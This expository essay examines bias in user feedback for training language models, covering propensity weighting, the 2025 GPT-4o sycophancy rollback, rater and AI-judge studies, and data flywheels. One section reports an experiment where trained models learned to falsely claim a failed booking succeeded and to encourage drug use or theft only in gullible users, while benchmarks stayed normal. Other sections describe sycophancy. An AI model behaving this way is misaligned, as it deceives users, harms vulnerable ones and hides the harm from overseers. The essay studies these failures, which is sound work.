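*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) applies inverse-propensity weighting to search. The propensity is the probability that a user looks at a result, and each click counts as one divided by that probability. A click on a result that few people see therefore counts for more. In the example below, 30% of the people who see result A find it relevant and click on it, compared with 60% for result B.

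| Result | Position | Share of users who look | Clicks in 1,000 searches | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 80% | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| B | Fourth | 20% | 120 | 5 | 600 |

Raw clicks favour A by two to one, but weighted clicks correctly favour B by two to one. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) shows theoretically that a ranking model trained on clicks weighted in this way converges to the model that true relevance labels would produce. Once the weights have removed the bias, only noise remains, which more clicks can reduce.

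The same arithmetic would correct the approval rate estimated from thumbs ratings. Dividing 400 thumbs-up by a response rate of 0.005 gives 80,000 satisfied readers, and dividing 400 thumbs-down by a response rate of 0.02 gives 20,000 dissatisfied ones, so approval is 80%. But the developer needs to know both response rates, which the log doesn't contain.

Search companies can measure propensities by showing the same result in different positions and comparing the clicks. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains the weighting method assuming the propensities are known, and treats estimating them as a separate problem. A chat developer can run similar experiments on the display, for instance by moving the thumbs buttons, but these don't measure how much more willing an angry user is to press them than a contented one. The best substitute is a survey of randomly chosen users in which nearly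 everyone answers, perhaps for a small payment. The developer can compare its results with the thumbs to estimate how often angry and contented users press the buttons. Chai Research asked for ratings on 5% of responses, but unless nearly everyone replies to such a request, the ratings can still be biased because users who agree to give them may differ from those who don't.

Inverse propensity weighting fails when a propensity is zero, since no weight can recover the opinion of someone who never rates anything. Very small propensities cause a milder problem. Suppose 99 of 100 ratings come from people who respond 10% of the time, and one comes from a person who responds 0.1% of the time. The 99 ratings get a weight of 10 each and the last gets 1,000, so one person supplies half the total weight. The usual formula for effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives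 about 4, so removing the bias has lost about 96% of the information. Capping the weights restores some of that information but also some of the bias.

Weights also change only how much a response counts, so they cannot remove clicks that people should not have made. If searchers click on a poor result because they trust whatever comes first, dividing those clicks by a propensity still leaves them in the total. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes affine corrections, which subtract an amount as well as rescaling. A thumbs-up for a wrong answer that sounded right is a similar problem. To correct for it, the developer would need to know how often users are fooled on each kind of question. Inverse-propensity weighting can therefore correct for who responds and what the screen shows them, at least in principle, but not for users' mistaken judgments.

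### Simulated users in 2024

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, is an early experiment on how training on mistaken approval changes a policy. The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they used KTO to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the updated model.

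In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket for the user and the booking tool failed. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel.

In another experiment, simulated users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use or theft, and at first all of them gave a good rating if the assistant encouraged them to give in. The team then made most users reward sensible advice, leaving a small minority who rewarded encouragement. Each conversation began with a short description of the user, and the minority's descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone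 else normal advice. The effect did not depend on the exact hint.

A calculation shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose a harmful reply earns +1 from susceptible users and −1 from everyone else, while a sensible reply earns 0 from susceptible users and +1 from everyone else.

| Policy | Average reward with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Harmful replies to everyone | −0.96 |
| Sensible replies to everyone | 0.98 |
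| Harmful replies to susceptible users only | 1.00 |

The third policy does best however small the group is, provided the model can recognise the group's members. More traffic makes them easier to recognise. In a product with a million conversations a day, a group that accounts for 2% of them provides 20,000 examples a day to learn from.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about the booking and more often talked users out of the trip, which is harder to detect. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models mostly scored close to the original, and the model trained with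 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

The team designed these simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model trained this way can learn a strategy aimed at a minority of users, and that average scores can hide it. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, though they expect stronger training methods to make the problem worse.

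They also note that hired annotators and AI judges can be fooled too. But a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its response, while a user's messages reveal much more about the user. The model can therefore learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't pick out the gullible ones.

Some people may also give misleading feedback on purpose, which is easier when the signal is rare. A product with 10 million messages a day and one heart per thousand messages collects 10,000 hearts a day. An organised group could match that total with 500 accounts sending 20 hearts each, while producing only 0.1% of the messages. Developers can limit how much each account counts, discard accounts that behave alike, and check whether a sudden change in ratings comes from a few sources. These measures also discard some feedback from honest enthusiasts. A group needs more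 accounts to sway the ratings of a larger product, but growth gives less protection on subjects that few people ask about.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case followed less than six months after Williams and colleagues published their experiment. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

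The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

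Changes that are harmless separately can do this together because reinforcement learning responds to the total reward. If flattery lowers a response's primary reward by 1.0 point and one change adds a bonus of 0.7 for it, the total is still 0.3 lower than without flattery. With a different change that adds 0.5, the total is 0.5 lower. With both changes, it is 0.2 higher, and training starts to favour flattery. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its reward weights.

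OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy, though people often retell the episode as if thumbs data were the only cause. OpenAI also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report a training run without the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change that reward caused.

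Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

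OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two responses and patterns of use. The update had been trained partly on thumbs ratings, so the test shared a bias with the training reward. A test with a hundred times as many users would have had the same bias and made OpenAI more confident in the release. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the test results were favourable, a decision it now calls wrong.

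On the night of Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had helped to cause the fault, but it may also have helped OpenAI to notice it, since feedback was among the signals the company was monitoring that weekend.

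In the first account, OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counts heavily. In the second, it said that behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes run an early trial with volunteers. The tests and the blocking rule address the failure most directly, because they don't depend on whether users liked the model. A volunteer trial could repeat the mistake if volunteers report only what they enjoy.

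OpenAI did not give up on thumbs data, arguing that it is often useful because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". In BlenderBot's case, crowdworkers approved of about half the messages that users had disliked, though ChatGPT's users may complain for better reasons. Even accurate complaints would still give a model an incentive to agree with everyone, because it can avoid many complaints that way. Meta faces the same risk. Its CharacterFlywheel team listed flattery among four biases in its users' signals and kept those signals out of reinforcement learning.

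### How much people prefer agreement

The GPT-4o episode does not show how strongly people favour agreement or where that preference stops. Cheng and colleagues measured its strength in two experiments. In one, 804 people read a single AI response after imagining themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict of their own over eight rounds of live chat. Each participant was randomly assigned an AI that either supported or criticised them. The table gives the effect of support on seven-point scales, with the relative change in brackets.

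| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 (9%) | +0.46 (9%) |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +0.83 (13%) | +0.61 (13%) |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 (6%) | +0.43 (8%) |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 (6%) | +0.45 (9%) |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 (62%) | +1.03 (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 (−28%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

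The effect on ratings is modest. The confidence interval for quality in the live chat implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the supportive AI would give a higher rating than one with the critical AI about 59% of the time. That 59-to-41 preference is still several times stronger than the one in this section's opening example, and 10,000 ratings would be more than enough to detect it.

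*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, adds an experiment with 801 people. Half of them believed a person had written the response, but this made no significant difference to the effect on their judgment. Supportive responses again made people surer they were in the right (by 43%) and less willing to make amends (by 21%). A warmer, more human tone did not change those two effects in the earlier experiment either, so removing friendly phrases from a sycophantic answer would probably not make it harmless.

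The study's weak point is its comparison of a supportive AI with a critical one. In the live chat, the researchers told the critical AI to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so people may have rated the supportive AI higher partly because they disliked being condemned. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so in many cases the critical AI may have been as unfair as the supportive one. A neutral AI would have shown how much of the gap in ratings came from liking flattery and how much from disliking blame.

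Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. Three were instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth was an ordinary assistant with no instructions. All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, however, the objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the ordinary assistant with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version with 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%.

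Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one on five-point scales, by 0.78 for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a second study, 198 people used the assistants for advice on two emails. An AI grader rated the final emails about equally good whichever version people had used.

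People in these studies did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accuracy figures came from factual questions, while the ratings came from discussions of opinion, which had no correct answers. The instructions changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree, so a more tactful objective version might have done better. With about 50 people per version, a difference of a quarter of a point could easily have gone unnoticed.

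Two more experiments help show where users' preference for flattery stops. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged responses to personal and work conflicts, with the responses ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Trust and perceived competence rose as responses moved from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the responses became sycophantic. In most conditions, the most flattering responses did not seem the warmest.

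The studies suggest that people penalise bluntness more reliably than they reward flattery. If so, user ratings would push a blunt model towards agreement and keep it there, and might make a gushing model less flattering. But the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three tests where a neutral model would score about 50%, and it conceded many facts under pressure. Ratings like those in Naveed and Fain's study would not make it more accurate, since they favoured it over the version that held firm.

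A preference for support may not be an error. The people who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so they seem to have known what they were choosing. Someone who wants comfort after a quarrel may be right to prefer a supportive answer. Whether the resulting label is biased depends on what the developer wants the model to be good at, so users' ratings alone can't settle the question.

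Annotators have their own biases, and their written guidelines can add more, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging showed. Annotators and users don't make all the same mistakes, so a developer with feedback from both can look for responses on which they disagree. Meta got a similar warning when its two reward models disagreed about version 12 of CharacterFlywheel. But comparing annotators with users misses any bias both groups share, which may well include a preference for responses that agree with them.

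## Paid raters, AI judges and automatic checks

A developer needs another source of judgments to catch a bias that annotators and users share. Unit tests, for example, are unaffected by flattery. AI judges, which are language models that assess other models' responses, can label millions of pairs cheaply, but they have their own biases.

### The price of a paid judgment

Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A label from a frontier AI model costs less than a cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for one from GPT-4. A human label therefore cost about 11 times as much as an AI label in 2023, and at least 100 times as much in 2026.

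Developers usually buy labels under a contract. Lambert says a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. They use the early batches mainly to calibrate the work, and the buyer often throws much of that data away. At $5 a label, $500,000 buys 100,000 labels. A product with a million messages a day collects about that many thumbs ratings in a month.

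Experts cost more. *RAVEL* (2026) paid people with training in writing $10 to score nine AI-written texts, or $1.11 a score, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.71. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 judgments of legal work from practising lawyers and valued their time at $48,500, or about $16 a judgment, though many of them worked for free. In *ProfBench* (2025), each annotator spent 10 to 20 hours on a task, which included writing the prompt and grading criteria and assessing the responses.

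Experts do not always agree on scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own criteria before scoring, and their scores for one case ranged from 0% to 100%. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators applied ready-made criteria to research reports and reached a kappa of 0.84 before any disagreements were resolved. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the agreement among experts comes from giving them the criteria in advance, so experts given the wrong criteria would agree on the wrong score.

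### HelpSteer3 and its quality controls

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest recent open sets of human preference labels. The NVIDIA team took prompts from WildChat and from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations volunteered by ChatGPT users. Seventeen models wrote the responses, and more than 6,400 annotators judged them. The final set has 40,476 pairs. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering work experience for code, and fluency in the language for non-English tasks.

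Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, and each gave a short reason. They could search the web but not use a language model. The team kept the three scores that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points.

If five annotators scored a pair 3, 2, 2, −1 and −3, the team would keep the first three scores and record a clear preference, although two of the five chose the other response. After this filtering, the labels had a weighted kappa of 0.89 (a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more). This figure covers only the labels the team kept, so it isn't comparable with the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators.

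These controls reduce noise, but the instructions given to annotators can still introduce bias. Annotators of code had to consider comments and style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels picked the correct program in 54.8% of coding pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, on JudgeBench, which scores only correctness. Wang and colleagues think the instructions may explain the poor result, and suggest combining these labels with data on correctness.

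Length also influenced the labels. When both answers were short, a reward model trained on the English data chose the right one in 84.6% of pairs. When the wrong answer was longer, its accuracy fell to 59.8%. The accuracy of a model trained on the multilingual data fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Yet training with the English reward model raised Llama-3.3-70B's Arena Hard score more, from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 for the multilingual one. An AI model grades Arena Hard, so part of that gap may arise because the grader also scores long answers higher.

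### AI judges and written criteria

To label a pair, a developer gives the judge the prompt, both responses and some instructions, and asks which response is better. The developer shuffles the order of the responses to cancel position bias. Asking several times and taking the majority answer can remove some noise, but none of the judge's consistent biases. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 prefers its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels will learn that preference.

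AI judges are also less accurate on some kinds of prompt. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 labelled problem-solving prompts much less accurately than open questions. Labelling mathematics and multiple-choice questions in several stages raised overall accuracy by 9.75%.

Instead of asking which response is better, a developer can give the judge a rubric, a list of written criteria with points attached. A simple score is

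score = (points earned − points deducted) / points available

Suppose a user wants a letter to reclaim a rental deposit. The rubric gives 5 points for stating the deadline, 3 for listing the evidence and 2 for a polite tone, and deducts 4 for citing a law that doesn't exist. A rude letter that states the deadline, lists the evidence and cites an invented law scores (8 − 4) / 10, or 0.4. The points for each item show what was wrong with the letter, which a thumbs-down doesn't.

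Good rubrics take a lot of expert time. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics. An AI judge can then apply the criteria to any number of responses. *DRBench Pro* paid about $0.27 for each long report its judge assessed. Developers still need experts to check the judge, and *Thomson* (2026) recommends screening the guidelines for gaps before experts spend time on them.

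Choosing between two answers can work better than scoring them against a rubric. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers of three intended quality levels to 30 legal tasks, then had lawyers either score the answers against a rubric or choose the better of two. Individual choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores. When combined into a ranking for each task, the choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half the time, and AI graders showed the same pattern. But the three levels came from different prompts to Claude, and the rubrics may have measured qualities that those prompts hardly changed.

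Rubrics can also make Bradley-Terry scores comparable across prompts. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, combine the two methods for search results. An AI judge first ranks the documents found for each query, which gives every document a score θ. The judge then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it answers the query directly. The team fits

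P(document passes a question) = sigmoid(γ · (τ · θ + α − β))

where β is the question's difficulty and γ is how sharply it separates good documents from bad. Both are the same for all queries. The other two numbers, τ and α, stretch and shift each query's scores until they predict the answers, which puts all queries on one scale. The correlation between a query's average score and the average grade from human annotators rose from 0.54 to 0.80. The team didn't test the method on chat, where the same problem arises.

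### Skywork-Reward-V2: people and models together

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Skywork AI combined human and AI labels on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. More than 99% of the pairs contained text written by language models. The team checked the labels, removed or corrected bad ones, and kept 26 million pairs.

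Curation began with eight rounds on a smaller pool. In each round, annotators checked some pairs carefully, and the team used these "gold" labels to find mistakes in the current reward model. For each gold pair, the team then looked for similar unchecked pairs. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct choice, the number of pairs to retrieve is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 · (1 − p), rounded up

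The pipeline retrieved eight similar pairs for each pair the reward model got wrong, and one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. Several AI judges then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. A few human judgments therefore guided many AI labels, mostly where the reward model was weak.

The rest of the curation was automatic. The team trained a second reward model on the gold labels alone and kept a pair only if the original label agreed with this model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from earlier rounds.

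The team tested the parts of this process on an earlier version of the data. The table gives the reward model's average benchmark score.

| Treatment of the pairs | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by AI judges and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with rejected pairs reversed and added back | 73.0 | 83.0 |

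In a separate run, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement. But a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size.

The gain also depended on what annotators had to work with. Judgments from annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain, and 3.2 points when they could also search the web, run code and consult language models. Users who vote between two answers usually see only what the first group saw.

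Re-labelling the gold pairs gave a similar result. Unaided annotators matched the gold label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, while AI judges alone matched it on 75% and 63%. AI judges given human guidance and similar gold examples matched it on 93% and 84%. The gold labels came from the team's own procedure, so these figures measure how well each method reproduces that procedure's labels, not how often it is right. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on everything, and current AI judges might do better without human help than the ones tested here.

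Fewer than 20 people did the human labelling over about nine months. The team estimates that it cost $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, less than Lambert's figure, perhaps partly because some of the paper's authors labelled without pay. For planning, the team suggests $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a guided AI label and $0.01 for an automatic consistency check. At those prices, 50,000 human labels, 300,000 AI labels and a million checks would together cost $50,000.

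The paper also directly compares users, annotators and an AI judge, which is rare. The team trained a reward model in the same way on each of the popular public datasets. Three are relevant here: 100,000 user votes from Arena, annotators' labels from HelpSteer3, and GPT-4's labels from UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for each reward model.

| Source of labels | Other Arena votes | Correct answers (PPE) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
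|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users (Arena) | 69.4 | 60.3 | 58.4 | 59.8 | 61.7 |
| Paid annotators (HelpSteer3) | 65.5 | 59.6 | 70.4 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4 (UltraFeedback) | 64.4 | 61.8 | 71.8 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Training on users' votes gave the best predictions of other users' votes but by far the worst results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better response regardless of style. On the PPE test of correct answers, the three sources differed by about two points. The datasets also differ in size, prompts and responses, so the source of the labels may not explain every gap. The Arena data has an advantage in the first column because the test votes come from the same site.

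### Checks that need no judge

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish, with every sentence starting with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the starting letters. Programs can also check code by running unit tests, and check a calculation by comparing the result with a known answer.

Such a reward has very few random errors. By the noise formula in the section on traffic, a check that is wrong 1% of the time needs only 4% more labels than a perfect one. The reward also stays accurate as the policy changes, because a unit test works equally well on old and new responses.

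A check measures only what its author wrote into it. "Goldfish go. Goldfish glide. Goldfish grow." satisfies the rule about the letter g but is a poor poem. If a programming task has three tests, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass them all. Wang and colleagues name creativity, pace and plot as qualities of a story that are hard to verify. The consequences of advice may take months to appear and depend on much else in the person's life.

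About 40% of the prompts in Skywork's pool were coding and mathematics, another 40% were information-seeking and 11% were requests for advice. Public datasets don't match any one product's traffic, but these shares suggest that automatic checks can't cover a large part of ordinary use, which needs some kind of judge.

The next table sets the five sources side by side.

| Source | Cost per label | Noise | Main biases | Requests covered | Speed |
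|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | No fee, but collection and filtering cost money | Xu and colleagues: crowdworkers approved of about half of BlenderBot's disliked messages | Agreement, warmth, and who chooses to respond | The product's own | Jackson and colleagues: usually within an hour for Composer |
| Annotators | Lambert: $1 to over $10 | Liu and colleagues: 81% match with gold labels on objective pairs, 76% on subjective ones | Instructions, length | Any that the developer sends | Lambert: weekly batches |
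| Experts | Yang and colleagues: about $16 of lawyers' time | *DRBench Pro*: kappa of 0.84 with shared criteria | Gaps in the criteria | Small sets of difficult tasks | *ProfBench*: 10 to 20 hours a task |
| AI judges | Lambert: under $0.01 | Liu and colleagues: 75% match on objective pairs, 63% on subjective ones | Length, position, the judge's own style | Any | Seconds |
| Automatic checks | Computing time | Very low if the check is complete | Whatever the check leaves out | Mathematics, code, fixed formats | Seconds to minutes |

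### Users supply the prompts, others supply the reward

User feedback is strongest on coverage and speed, and weakest on noise and bias. A developer can therefore collect requests and complaints from users but use other sources to score responses. HelpSteer3 took its prompts from users and paid for every judgment, and Meta's CharacterFlywheel relied mainly on annotators even though it had millions of users.

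Suppose users of an assistant often complain about its answers on tax deadlines. The developer collects the complaints and sends a sample to annotators, who look up the rules. An accountant turns the common mistakes into a rubric, an AI judge applies it to thousands of new responses, and an automatic check compares the dates with an official list. The developer uses the results as rewards to train a new model, then releases it to some users in an A/B test. The complaints determine what the developer works on but are not used as labels.

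Mistakes in the feedback then do less damage, because the developer can discard flagged messages that turn out not to be real complaints. If annotators review flagged messages at $1 each and 61% are real complaints, as with GPT-4o-mini's detector, the developer pays $1.64 for each real complaint.

Human reviewers don't need to check every label. *RLTHF* (2025) started with GPT-4o's labels and had people correct a selected 6% to 7% of the data. The resulting policy beat one trained entirely on human labels. Adding the same number of human labels to randomly chosen examples helped less. An AI judge scored the policies and may have favoured the method that relied more on AI labels.

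Keeping users' ratings out of the reward also keeps them useful as an independent check on the model. A fall in ratings is then evidence that something is wrong, though a rise is less reassuring because users may still like flattery. OpenAI had partly lost this check when it tested GPT-4o in April 2025.

A serious objection to this arrangement is that only the person who asked knows what they meant, and a developer who scores responses with annotators and rubrics is deciding for users what is good for them. Liu and colleagues concede that their procedure, which tells annotators what to value in each pair, may miss the preferences of minorities. A rubric also leaves out whatever its author did not think of. In the comparison above, Arena votes predicted other users' choices better than either paid or AI labels did. Jin and colleagues likewise found that what users complained about was most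 useful for predicting what those same users would like.

The objection is strongest on tone, taste and personal writing, where the user is the authority and a developer who ignores users' votes discards the best evidence available. It is much weaker on tax deadlines, which users can't check by reading the answer. Users can also influence the reward indirectly. For example, a developer might revise a rubric after many users complain that answers are too long, though the developer is still free to ignore them. The sources also overlap, since WildReward needed an AI classifier to interpret users' messages.

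### Does a large user base give a lasting lead?

Many people in the industry believe in a data flywheel, in which users make a model better, a better model attracts more users, and the leading company therefore pulls further ahead. *Echo* (2026) argues that wide deployment exposes a model to rare professional requirements missing from internet text, and that learning from them creates a "self-reinforcing Strategic Moat".

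*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the loop into an equation. If D is a company's stock of useful data and Q its traffic, then

change in D = η · Q − μ · D

where η is the amount of useful data per unit of traffic and μ is the rate at which old data loses its value. The stock stops growing when D = η · Q / μ. In this model, if the loop is weak, several companies can coexist, and above a certain strength one company takes the whole market. The paper derives that threshold from theory, and real values of η and μ are unknown.

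The equation also shows why a lead may not last. Suppose a company gains 100,000 labels a month and its stock loses 10% of its value each month. The stock levels off at a million labels. A newcomer with the same traffic reaches 70% of that within a year, and a company that lost its users would lose half its stock's value in seven months.

Having more comparisons may also add little. If the logarithmic rule in the section on traffic holds for user feedback, a company with 100,000 comparisons gets about nine-tenths of the benefit that a leader gets from a million.

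Rare requests favour the large company more clearly. If one message in 100,000 concerns a particular tax treaty, a product with 100 million messages a day gets 1,000 of them a day, while one with 10,000 messages a day gets one every ten days. A company with more traffic can also detect smaller improvements in an A/B test. Twenty releases that each improve some measure by 1% compound to a 22% gain, and a competitor with little traffic couldn't tell which of its own changes had helped. But this is only useful if the measure reflects quality, and measures of what users like may not.

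Some strong results have come from developers that did not depend on a large user base of their own. On Arena Hard, NVIDIA's policy model scored 87.0, compared with 79.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 and 79.2 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Skywork's best reward model, built with public data and a handful of annotators, led all the open ones on seven benchmarks. However, NVIDIA started from Meta's Llama and used prompts from people who were talking to ChatGPT, and Skywork's annotators and AI judges used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both projects therefore got some of the benefit of other companies' large user bases, and their results don't show how well they would have done without it.

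The feedback doesn't always go to the company that makes the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a flywheel for businesses that build products on other companies' models. Cursor combines models from several developers, and it can use what its users accept or reject to improve its own tests and its adaptations of those models. A model developer may therefore process a lot of traffic but learn little about which answers worked.

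A large company can also stay ahead for reasons unrelated to feedback. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) judged the benefits of user data to be minor compared with economies of scale in building the models, though it appeared before most of the pipelines described here. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) notes that an improvement that raises engagement by 5% brings more profit to a company with more users, and that profit can pay for computing power. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that an assistant's memory of its user makes it hard to leave. That would keep users from switching even if a competitor had a better model.

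These causes are hard to separate, because the companies with the most users also tend to have the most money, computing power and experienced staff, and because good models attract users. A company could separate them by training the same model twice, once with feedback from all its users and once with feedback from a random 1% of them, and comparing the results on tests that do not depend on users' approval. Several companies have enough traffic to do this, but none appears to have published such a result. For now, there is better evidence for an advantage on rare requests and in release testing than for a lasting lead in general quality.
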